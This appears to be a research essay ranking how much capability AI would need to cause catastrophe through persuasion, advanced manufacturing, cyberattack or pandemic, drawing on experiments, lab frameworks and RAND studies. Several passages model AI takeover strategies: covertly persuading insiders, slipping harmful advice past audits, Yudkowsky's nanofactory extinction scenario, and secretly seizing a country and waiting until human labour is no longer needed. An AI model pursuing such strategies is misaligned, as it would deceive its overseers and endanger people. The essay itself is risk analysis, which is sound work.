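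Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. The best-fitting curve predicts that training with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade could matter more. One such method raised a small open model, which can run on a modest computer, from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model from the previous year. A propagandist therefore doesn't need the best AI, so safeguards on the leading models can do little to prevent a mass shift.

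Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), studied the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants exchanged a few rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. These effects are larger than those researchers usually find for television and video adverts. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

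The American figure is probably the better guide to a bitterly fought election, in which most voters have already heard the arguments. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would hold in ordinary political life. A voter who has agreed to hear the other side for money may be more open to it than one who gets an unexpected message, although knowing the AI's purpose could have made some participants more resistant.

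Both projects found that supplying a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective approach, but both also found a problem with accuracy. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots that gave the most information also gave the most misinformation.

None of these experiments measured how many people would have such a conversation without being paid. Each tested one persuader at a time, with nobody arguing the other side. A 10-point shift on an opinion scale may come mostly from firm opponents becoming less firm, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed their vote.

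### From opinion to action

The AI systems that change opinions most are not necessarily the ones that best move people to act, so opinion surveys may not show which systems are most dangerous. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

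However, the AI models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was the best method for changing minds but the least effective of eight for getting signatures, although it still added 16 points. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the petition, whereas opinions changed mostly among those who had not.

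In one respect, this makes it easier to get people to act, because a persuader can look for people who already agree instead of converting others. An AI trying to cause violence might do better with a few thousand angry people than with millions of indifferent ones. But signing a petition takes a minute and requires no sacrifice. The experiments don't show whether the same methods would get anyone to risk a job or a prison sentence, and I would not assume that they would.

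Large-scale harm usually also requires coordination, which can take little effort when each person's action gives the next person a reason to act. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, partly because messages among investors had warned that others were about to. Nobody had to hold the belief for more than a few hours, so it would not have mattered that opinions fade over months. The US government also responded quickly, guaranteeing all the bank's deposits three days later. A persuader hoping to cause $100 billion of damage would have to start a panic that spread to many banks before governments could stop it.

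Mass killing has required organisation as well as belief. During the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, in which at least half a million people died, the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill Tutsi. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott later estimated that its broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of the participation in the violence. Militias, local officials and the army organised much of the violence. An AI that could only change people's opinions would have to use that influence to build such organisations or take over existing ones, probably in several countries at once to reach tens of millions of deaths.

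### The price of attention

AI can hold up its side of a conversation for almost no money. In the debater experiments it wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, which costs a few pence at ordinary prices, whereas the canvassers earned £140 an hour. But the participants received about £12 an hour, so 14 minutes of their attention cost about £2.80, far more than the AI's text. Karnofsky's persuasion tripwire measures effect per dollar, so a cheaper or cleverer AI helps little on that measure if people's attention remains expensive.

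Suppose a campaign using AI to persuade voters has to switch 50,000 of five million votes, and one conversation in 50 switches a vote. It then needs 2.5 million conversations, equal to half the electorate. If one person in 20 accepts an invitation to talk, the campaign must send 50 million invitations, or ten per voter. If the AI were twice as persuasive, the campaign would still have to send five per voter. A close election decided in a few districts would require far fewer invitations.

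Some campaigns and covert influence operations already hold two-way AI conversations with voters, according to sources that Hackenburg and colleagues cite in the debater study. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that altered its own popular chatbot would not need to recruit an audience, so the threshold for a mass shift in opinion depends more on who controls the channel than on how well the AI argues.

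The evidence is mixed on whether AI will overcome indifference by tailoring each conversation to the listener. The 2025 experiments showed that conversation clearly persuades better than a fixed message, but giving the model personal information added only about 0.4 points on average. That information was mostly demographic details, political leanings and a participant's explanation of their starting view. An AI that had read someone's private messages for a year might do better.

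Rival persuaders also limit a mass shift in opinion. If two parties use equally good AI, much of the effect may cancel out, as it often does with advertising. That protection is weaker where one side controls the media, and it fails if one company supplies both parties and decides which positions its models will argue for. It also may not help against a panic, which may be over before anyone can reply.

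Even a campaign that persuades people may not produce the intended outcome. Voters can elect a candidate who ignores the people who paid for the campaign, and a frightened public may demand the opposite of what the propagandist wanted. An attacker who only wants disorder has less need to control the outcome, but will find it harder to predict how much damage the disorder will do.

### When a few people are enough

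Targeted persuasion avoids the shortage of attention because an AI can spend months on one person. It can also succeed without much argument. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of his colleagues. He only had to think he was following instructions, not adopt a new belief about the world.

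People with access have also acted on an AI's behalf out of conviction. In 2022 Google suspended Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that its chatbot LaMDA was a person. He published conversations with it and said he had helped it consult a lawyer. LaMDA was far weaker than today's models, and no one had trained it to win him over. But we can't infer from one case among thousands of employees how often an AI could persuade someone to act for it, or whether it could choose whom to persuade.

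A failed approach to an insider sets the AI back more than a failure in a mass campaign, because the insider may report it. Suppose an AI approaches insiders one at a time and persuades 2% of them, and one in ten of those who refuse alerts the security staff. If the first alert ends the attempt, the AI has at most about a 17% chance of persuading anyone before it is reported, however many insiders there are. To reach 50%, it would have to persuade at least about 9% of the people it approached.

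Organisations can raise that figure by requiring two people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI has a 9% chance of persuading each person, and the chances are independent, it has less than a 1% chance of persuading both. Such rules are common for large payments and in handling nuclear weapons, but they often don't apply to the most senior person. The US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval, although other people have to carry out the order.

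The experiments are little help in choosing a success rate for this calculation. They measured average effects across thousands of strangers who had nothing to lose. A general or a bank's administrator has training, colleagues and a career at stake, which should make persuasion harder. But a long relationship could make it easier, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people we know can be unusually effective. For an outcome that one person could cause, the 50% threshold might be anywhere from slightly above present systems to far beyond them.

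### Advice that nobody checks

An AI adviser does not need to seek attention, because people come to it with questions. It can influence their decisions by leaving an option off a list or describing one risk in more detail than another, without having to change anyone's mind on a subject they care about.

Institutions have deferred to much simpler systems. Between 1999 and 2015, British prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 people who ran local post offices, after the Post Office's Horizon accounting software showed money missing from their branches. Many of the shortfalls were software errors. The accused said so, but for years managers and courts trusted Horizon's figures instead. Horizon had no ability to persuade, so this kind of deference requires little capability from the system.

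Steering an institution towards catastrophe requires more capability. The AI would have to know which decisions mattered, give good advice on nearly everything else, and keep its bad advice from standing out. How hard this is depends on the institution's checks. If officials examine one recommendation in 20 at random, there is a 60% chance that they miss all of ten harmful ones (0.95¹⁰). If they examine one in five, the chance falls to 11%. These figures assume that examiners recognise bad advice when they see it, which becomes less likely as the advice becomes more technical and the examiners rely on AI themselves.

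Dependence on an AI adviser takes years to develop, which gives people time to notice, but it is the version of mass persuasion most likely to last. Once an organisation has lost the staff who used to do the work, dropping the adviser means doing that work badly for a while, which gives an advantage to any competitor that keeps its own. This version suits an AI acting for itself or whoever controls its training, because an outsider would first have to tamper with the model. It is a more plausible route to permanent loss of human control than to sudden mass death, though an adviser to an army could contribute to either.

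No published experiment described here followed people who took an AI's advice for months on matters within their own jobs. Such a study would provide the most important missing measurement for the dependence version. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a subject for future work because they don't know whether the effects would accumulate or fade each time.

### Where persuasion stands in company frameworks

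In a February 2025 update, OpenAI still listed persuasion among the risks its framework evaluated, two months before removing it. The new framework tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria: there is a plausible path to severe harm, the capability can be measured, the threat is severe, the threat is newly possible because of AI, and the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these criteria persuasion fails.

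A mass shift in opinion most likely fails the last criterion, because it happens slowly and gives opponents time to answer. The sharp decline in the September 2026 follow-up supports OpenAI on this point. But the criterion is a weaker reason to exclude targeted persuasion, because later doubts don't undo an order that someone has already carried out, and dependence may become very hard to reverse. OpenAI also left persuasion off its separate list of dangers that need more research, which is harder to defend. One item on that list, the ability to act for long periods without direction, does include deceiving people when an attack requires it, so the list still covers part of targeted persuasion.

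OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures apply to mass persuasion organised by OpenAI's customers, but do little about a propagandist using an open model. Manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union.

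Google, by contrast, covers manipulation in its main framework. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls a critical capability level (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026) applies this level to models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk has only begun.

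To test for manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) measures participants' attitudes, randomly assigns each person to an AI or to a comparison without AI, and then measures both their attitudes and their behaviour. Some models have explicit instructions to steer the participant and others do not, which helps to separate how well manipulation works from how readily a model attempts it. Measuring behaviour is an improvement over a questionnaire because opinion change predicted signatures poorly in the petition experiments.

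Google does not recommend especially costly security for models at this level. It reasons that the harm would develop more slowly than in other fields and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. This reasoning is sensible for a campaign aimed at millions of voters, because newspapers and political opponents have time to challenge the campaign's claims. An official persuaded in private lacks that protection, unless the organisation requires a second person to sign off on the decision.

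## Advanced manufacturing: self-replicating machines and robots

The manufacturing route has the widest cognition-to-action gap of the four because an AI must first build its means of action, either a kind of machine that nobody has made before or a whole industry of robots that runs without people. The other three routes rely on things that already exist. A pathogen copies itself inside its victims' cells, a cyberattack runs on other people's computers, and a persuaded general already has an army.

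Expanding a self-copying system would be easier than building the first one. If a 1 kg factory and all its copies each made one copy a day, together they would weigh about a million tonnes after 30 days (2³⁰ kg). This route therefore depends almost entirely on whether anyone could build the first self-copying system and on how long each copy takes.

The route has two versions. Molecular manufacturing would build things molecule by molecule, which requires science that doesn't exist yet. Automated industry would use an enormous number of robots and factories much like today's.

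### Drexler and Smalley

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, devices that would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in position. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas until they collide. An assembler would control which molecules met and where, so in principle it could build a solid object to a plan that specified every atom. Drexler warned in the book that assemblers able to copy themselves would threaten people and all other life.

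Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers were impossible. He argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not detach. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes him as writing in 2001 that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

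Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003) contains four letters in which the two men continued the argument. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes (which make proteins in cells) also work without gripping single atoms.

Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water, where nobody could make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern industry. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and no roaming robots. He said computer-controlled conveyors and arms would carry the molecules, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping reactive molecules apart until the right moment. In his last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually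 produces the wrong reaction, because the right one requires all their atoms to move in a particular way. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

Drexler's design did not use the fingers Smalley described, and Smalley's claim about water was too strong, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reproduces a 2004 letter in which Drexler reported that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim. The objection about the short list of reactions is much stronger, and only experiments could settle it. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, claimed in 2004 that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, but that is weak evidence for his design if hardly anyone has tried to build it.

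### Ten months on diamond

A few researchers did try to develop nanofactories. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a review by a computational physicist, describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. The group hoped to place atoms on diamond, assemble complex structures and do so on a large scale by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

Almost all of their work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The atoms attached easily, but in four out of five simulations the tool didn't release them when it pulled away. A later simulation succeeded every time, which the physicist finds surprising. The first paper also found that two such tools would tend to fuse if they met.

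The project's only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. Good diamond surfaces took a lot of work to prepare. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, the team had to move it to a metal sample, restore it and move it back. The team then turned to silicon and operated a tiny mechanical switch, but nobody in the project placed carbon atoms on diamond.

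This is only weak evidence that molecular manufacturing is impossible, because the project was small and short of money. A commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* also notes that Drexler deliberately chose diamond as a difficult test case. The project is better evidence about how far a designer can get without experiments, because years of careful simulation had not prepared the researchers for the difficulty of seeing the surface they wanted to build on. The physicist guesses that, at the current rate of research, molecular manufacturing is at least 60 years away, if it ever arrives.

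### Yudkowsky's scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) thinks a sufficiently capable AI could build self-replicating machines much faster. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines one that emails DNA sequences to companies, which send back proteins. The AI pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form a crude nanofactory. The nanofactory builds more advanced machines, which he calls "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world, enter people's bodies and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this scenario a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence could do at least this much.

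Every step assumes that a design will work after few experiments or none.

| Step | What has to work with little testing |
|---|---|
| Design the proteins | They fold correctly and join into a machine unlike any that exists |
| Order and mix them | They arrive intact and assemble themselves, although the person mixing them doesn't know what they are for |
| Build the second machine | A soft machine made of protein produces hard parts made of something like diamond |
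| Copy it outdoors | The machines find materials and energy, survive the weather and copy themselves accurately |
| Spread and strike | They reach nearly everyone, stay unnoticed and act together |

Yudkowsky's scenario requires more than Drexler defended in 2003. Drexler's factories would stay in one place, but Yudkowsky's machines would have to gather their own materials and power while drifting through the atmosphere.

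*Contra EY* (2022), a reply on the forum LessWrong, says the scenario assumes, without stating it, that the AI can succeed without trial and error. This is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky argues in the essay presenting the scenario that a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would cost too much, so an AI would have to generalise from other things it had learned. He also expects a much more intelligent system to need less evidence than people do. In theory it might need very little, since 30 yes-or-no results are enough to pick one design out of a billion, provided that one of the designs is sound and each experiment rules out half of those that remain. A contaminated sample can mislead even a perfect reasoner, at least until it repeats the experiment.

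If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of working on a single try, allowing three independent tries per step would raise the plan's chance of success from 33% to 96%. But retries take time. If a round of ordering, mixing and measuring takes two weeks, 100 rounds in a row take nearly four years. Robotic laboratories could shorten each round. An AI could also run many experiments in parallel, but it would need more equipment and helpers, and somebody would be more likely to notice.

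Better predictions would also reduce the number of rounds. Yudkowsky points to AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that in 2020 predicted the shapes of many proteins very accurately. *Contra EY* objected that AlphaFold couldn't handle groups of proteins or the other molecules that attach to them, but AlphaFold 3 has handled many such combinations since 2024. Still, predicting the shape of a few molecules is much easier than predicting whether a machine made of thousands of them will work. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* adds that nobody can solve the exact quantum equations for systems of this size, and that even good approximations can take a supercomputer days or weeks.

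*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Molecular manufacturing would need many such experiments, at least at first.

### What biology proves

The usual reply to these criticisms is that self-replicating molecular machines already exist. A single-celled alga, a few thousandths of a millimetre across, copies itself using sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. Evolution produced it without planning, so an intelligent designer might do better.

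Algae are a good answer to anyone who thinks such machines would break the laws of physics, but they provide much less support for the later steps of Yudkowsky's scenario. They show that soft machines can copy themselves in water, which Smalley never denied, but not that diamond machines can do so in dry air. Evolution also took billions of years and a vast number of failures, and Yudkowsky's AI would have to succeed without either.

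Some of biology's apparent weaknesses may also have good reasons. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* explains that rotating parts are rare in proteins because other movements are usually more useful. Where rotation helps, cells do have rotary motors, such as those that turn the tails of swimming bacteria. The weak forces that hold proteins in shape are also an advantage, because wrongly joined parts can separate and rejoin, whereas a misplaced carbon atom in a diamond usually stays where it is.

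Living things also show how scarcity limits replication. If a bacterium and all its descendants divided every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. In practice they soon run out of food, and other organisms compete with them or eat them. Artificial machines might have no predators, but they would still need energy and materials.

It is impossible to give a meaningful capability threshold for molecular manufacturing. A system somewhat better than the best human research teams might be enough if each step can work after modest testing, but no level of intelligence is enough if one of the steps is chemically impossible.

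### What a self-sufficient AI would need

Automating industry requires no new physics, since motors, batteries, mines and chip factories already exist. But robots would have to take over the work that people do to make and run them. An AI could do without people only if it reached self-sufficiency, the ability to keep its power, chips and machines running without human labour.

*Contra EY* uses a pencil to illustrate the problem. The pencil's wood, graphite, lacquer, metal and rubber come from several countries. Making and moving them takes saws, railways, ships and power stations, so the pencil depends on the work of millions of people. Computer chips are far more complicated. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that use ultraviolet light to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. ASML buys parts from thousands of suppliers, and an AI would have to run or replace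 that whole network.

An AI could not get far by hacking existing factories. According to a comment reproduced in *Contra EY*, no factory on Earth runs entirely without people. Even a highly automated plant makes a particular set of products, and people bring in the raw materials, move work between production lines and refit the machines for anything new. The comment also estimates that turning raw materials into finished chips takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks in a factory that already has the right equipment.

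Power stations need fuel, inspections and spare parts. Repairs may be the hardest job to automate, because a repair crew may face a different fault each time, often in a cramped or dirty place, whereas a production line repeats the same movements all day.

An AI would not need all of this immediately. If 10% of its remaining chips failed each year, half would still work after about six and a half years. Solar panels can run for decades without fuel. An AI that could run on a small fraction of today's computing power might therefore survive for several years with a stock of spare parts and a modest number of capable robots. It would have to build a chip industry before the spares ran out.

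### How fast robots could build robots

The doubling time of an automated industry depends on how much equipment it makes, how much wears out and how much goes to other uses. Suppose that an industry has machines worth $100 billion, makes $80 billion of new machines a year and loses $10 billion to wear. If it reinvests everything, its growth rate is *r* = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year, and its doubling time is

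*T* = ln 2 / *r* = 0.693 / 0.7 ≈ 1 year

If half the output goes to consumers or an army, *r* falls to 0.3 and the doubling time rises to 2.3 years. Construction delays also slow growth. If each machine takes six months to build and install, growth at any time depends on the industry's size six months earlier. The growth rate then satisfies *r* = 0.8e^(−0.5*r*) − 0.1, which gives about 0.52 and a doubling time of 16 months.

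Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its physical output about once a year. The calculation uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder assumes that AI can do all human work, including controlling robots, at a competitive cost, and that there is no other new technology.

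*The industrial explosion* describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots replace the workers in the second, and nanotechnology follows in the third. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week.

| Source | Conditions | Doubling time |
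|---|---|---|
| Binder | Full automation, everything reinvested | About 1 year |
| Binder | The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Binder | Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Binder | No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| *The industrial explosion* | Robot factories with present physical technology | About 1 year |
| Davidson and MacAskill | A limit they discuss for much faster growth | 1 week |

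For industry to double in size every week, almost everything would have to be made quite differently from how it is made today. If chips took 14 weeks to make, for example, the chips in this week's robots would have entered production when the industry was about 1/16,000 of its current size (2¹⁴ = 16,384).

The yearly estimates are more plausible, but they describe an economy that is already automated. Binder expects a slower start because robots and the machine tools to make them are scarce today. In his model, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two.

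Binder also assumes that people cooperate. He argues that if robots could do 19 of every 20 tasks, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people freed from those tasks could do the remaining one. This is reasonable if people keep coming to work, but an AI that had killed or driven away its workers would have nobody to do the twentieth task, and production would stop if that task was essential. Self-sufficiency is therefore much harder to achieve than very fast growth.

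### Robots in 2026

Today's robots are a long way from either. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has doubled roughly every six months, but people build these robots, and most of them can't do much useful work. Buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Industrial arms are far more useful and common, with about 570,000 made a year, but their production has been doubling only about every eight years.

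Better AI could make the same hardware more useful. Binder notes that robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. He also calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour day and night would pay for itself in six weeks. This leaves out electricity, repairs and the cost of running the AI. But even if it took ten times as long, companies would buy as many of these robots as they could get.

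Manufacturers couldn't supply the robots at once. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's output of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. New robot factories take at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that humans manage and do the work, and they leave out the effect of robots building robots.

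Suppose the world one day has 10 million capable robots and a self-sufficient industry needs 160 million. Reaching that number would take four doublings, or four years at Binder's fastest rate and eight if each doubling takes two years. Both figures are guesses, but halving or doubling either would add or remove only one doubling. The larger uncertainty is when robots will become capable enough for this growth to begin.

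### Whether an AI would spare the people it needs

An AI that depends on human labour has a reason not to kill the people who provide it. If it killed most people before it had replaced them, its power stations would stop and its chips would eventually fail. *Contra EY* predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people, and argues that an AI that attacked earlier would risk its own destruction. This estimate is based mostly on the history of inventions such as aircraft and LED lighting, so it is a poor guide to a world with millions of AI engineers. However, the argument that an AI would have a reason to wait doesn't depend on the exact number.

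AI could contribute to a catastrophe even while it depends on human labour. An AI might not care whether it survives, as *Contra EY* acknowledges, or might expect its developers to replace it soon whatever it does. It might also misjudge how much it still needs people. A human attacker who uses AI to start a pandemic may not care what happens to the AI. An AI that needs human labour also doesn't necessarily need all eight billion people, so it could keep a workforce and treat everyone else as expendable.

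The best reply to the argument is that an AI could gain control first and build the machines it needs later. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which the AI first takes power in one country and rules secretly through people it controls. It then has the country build robots and factories, and attacks the rest of the world only when it no longer needs people. The post describes chip factories as the main difficulty and includes a guess that the building might take around a year.

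A year looks much too short. Binder expects doubling electricity generation alone to take a cooperating economy about four years, and the post says the new industry would have to become comparable in size to the world economy. Growth on that scale would be hard to hide, and the post says the country would be most vulnerable to foreign attack during this period. The plan also relies on the persuasion route, since the AI has to take over a government before it can order any factories.

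If robots are profitable, companies will build automated mines, factories and power stations of their own accord, and governments may help pay for them. An AI that wanted independence could cooperate and wait until that work was finished, so it may not have to hide the work or take over a government to start it. The AI's dependence on human labour would then protect people for as long as the building took, and each successful automation project would weaken that protection a little.

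People could also use an automated industry against each other. Binder points out that when production doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times its rival's output, including weapons. That lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, though nuclear weapons might deter an attack even by a much richer country. He also warns that governments would depend less on their citizens once machines did the work and the fighting. The people in charge of the machines could then take lasting control even if the AI had no aims of its own.

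## How the ranking changes with the outcome and the actor

The route that requires the least capability depends on the outcome. The early stages of a cyberattack are easy, but lasting damage is difficult to achieve. A pandemic is hard to start, but it is also hard to stop. A reasonable starting hypothesis is that large economic damage requires the least capability through a cyberattack, that mass death requires the least through a pandemic, and that no single route makes extinction or lasting control easy.

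The table shows how much each stage still requires after the intellectual work is done. It assumes a state or well-funded group with AI help, facing roughly today's defences.

| Stage | Engineered pandemic | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Mass persuasion | Advanced manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Narrow gap for a known pathogen, wide for a new one | Narrow | Narrow for mass opinion, unknown for a chosen official | Wide |
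| Execution | Wide | Narrow in office networks, medium in industrial plants | Medium, because attention is scarce | Very wide |
| Spread | Narrow | Narrow through shared software, wide from plant to plant | Wide | Narrow for self-copying machines, medium for robot factories |
| Persistence | Medium | Wide | Wide for opinions, narrow for dependence | Wide until the machines are self-sufficient |

Every route in the table has at least one gap that isn't narrow. The routes can't be ranked by counting their narrow gaps, because every stage has to succeed and one very wide gap can stop a route. A wide gap may also be irrelevant to a particular outcome. For example, engineers usually repair the damage from a cyberattack, but the repairs hardly help if the attack causes $100 billion in losses in the first week.

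### A ranking for each outcome

The ranking below is a judgement, because nobody has measured a 50% threshold for any of the four routes. It assumes the same actor and defences for each route. High confidence means roughly an 80% chance that a placing is right, medium about 60% and low about 40%. A random guess among four places would be right 25% of the time. Extinction and lasting control have separate rows because the routes rank quite differently for each.

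| Outcome | Cheapest | Second | Third | Most demanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage above $100 billion | Cyberattack (medium) | Pandemic (medium) | Persuasion (medium) | Manufacturing (high) |
| Tens of millions of deaths | Pandemic (high) | Persuasion (low) | Cyberattack (low) | Manufacturing (medium) |
| Extinction | Pandemic (low) | Manufacturing (low) | Persuasion (low) | Cyberattack (medium) |
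| Lasting control | Persuasion (low) | Manufacturing (low) | Cyberattack (low) | Pandemic (medium) |

The route listed first in a row requires less capability than the other three, but the least demanding route to extinction may still be out of reach.

Expert surveys provide only a limited check on this ranking. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But their survey puts biological weapons and cyberattacks in one category and counts either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so the results don't show which of the two routes the experts thought more likely to cause a catastrophe, or which kind of catastrophe they had in mind. The experts' answers also depend on whether anyone would attempt such an attack,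 which a capability threshold doesn't account for.

One of its results does give mild support for ranking persuasion lower. When the experts assumed that governments and companies took practical precautions, they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for weapons and cyberattacks, but not for false information. The support is mild because false information is only one part of the persuasion route.

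### Economic damage

Cyberattack ranks first because software can do nearly all the work, and because NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage without AI and without damaging any industrial plant. It is less clear that an attack could cause ten times as much and reach $100 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage. A few billion would fall well short of $100 billion. Some experts told the newspaper that a takeover of the whole internet is far-fetched. They may well be right, but an attacker would only need to compromise software that enough large companies share.

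The comparison between a cyberattack and a pandemic depends on one difficult step in each. If a group released a pathogen that spread as well as COVID-19, damage above $100 billion would be very likely, since COVID-19 cost trillions. The group's chance of causing that much damage is therefore close to its chance of making and releasing such a pathogen. A hacker's chance is close to the chance that a break-in grows to ten times the size of NotPetya. Most groups probably have better odds with the cyberattack. A state with an experienced biological laboratory might not, so confidence in the comparison is only medium.

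Persuasion can cause large financial losses that last only minutes. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The companies in the S&P 500 share index lost about $136 billion in market value, then regained it almost as quickly once people learned the report was false. Persuasion ranks third because losses reversed within minutes hardly count as damage.

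### Mass death

The influenza pandemic of 1918, which nobody designed, killed tens of millions of people. No known cyberattack has killed even a thousand. A pandemic pathogen causes most of the deaths by spreading on its own, whereas a cyberattack could kill as many people only if the damage went unrepaired for months across a continent or more. The pandemic route's placing is the best supported in the table, although it means only that a pandemic is easier to cause than the alternatives.

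How much easier AI makes an attack depends on what has held back would-be attackers. *AI and Cheap Weapons* distinguishes weapons that mostly require expertise, such as biological and cyber weapons, from nuclear weapons, which also require enrichment and heavy industry. AI can supply expertise much more readily than it can supply factories. The article describes the other requirements for a biological weapon as small enough for non-state groups to meet. Jeff Alstott similarly said in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) that the barriers to biological weapons had historically been information and knowledge.

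By contrast, The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* cites a 2025 RAND report that found turning AI advice into a working weapon would still take specialised skill and laboratory work. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because "knowledge" can include tacit knowledge. But *AI and Cheap Weapons* too readily assumes that AI can make up for a shortage of expertise. In the laboratory trial with novices, AI did not detectably change how many people completed the core tasks.

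Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity* that Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, fears an escaped virus far more than an escaped AI as a cause of millions of deaths. This gives the ranking some support, but the two dangers can overlap, because an AI trying to kill millions of people might use a virus.

Persuasion ranks second because someone who persuades or deceives a person in charge of nuclear warheads avoids the cost of building them. The Los Angeles Times quotes RAND researchers who concluded that AI could not cause nuclear use "at present" because of strict safeguards, but that this might change if governments brought AI into nuclear decision-making. This ranking therefore depends more on rules and habits in a few countries than on how persuasive AI becomes, and confidence in it is low.

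### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, examined whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tested it by looking for such a scenario. They did not count societal collapse or the death of nearly everyone as extinction.

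RAND's definition is stricter than some others. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes events that kill "almost all" people. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would meet that definition but not RAND's.

Of the three means of extinction the RAND team examined, nuclear weapons looked the least likely to work. Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as finding "no plausible way" for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction.

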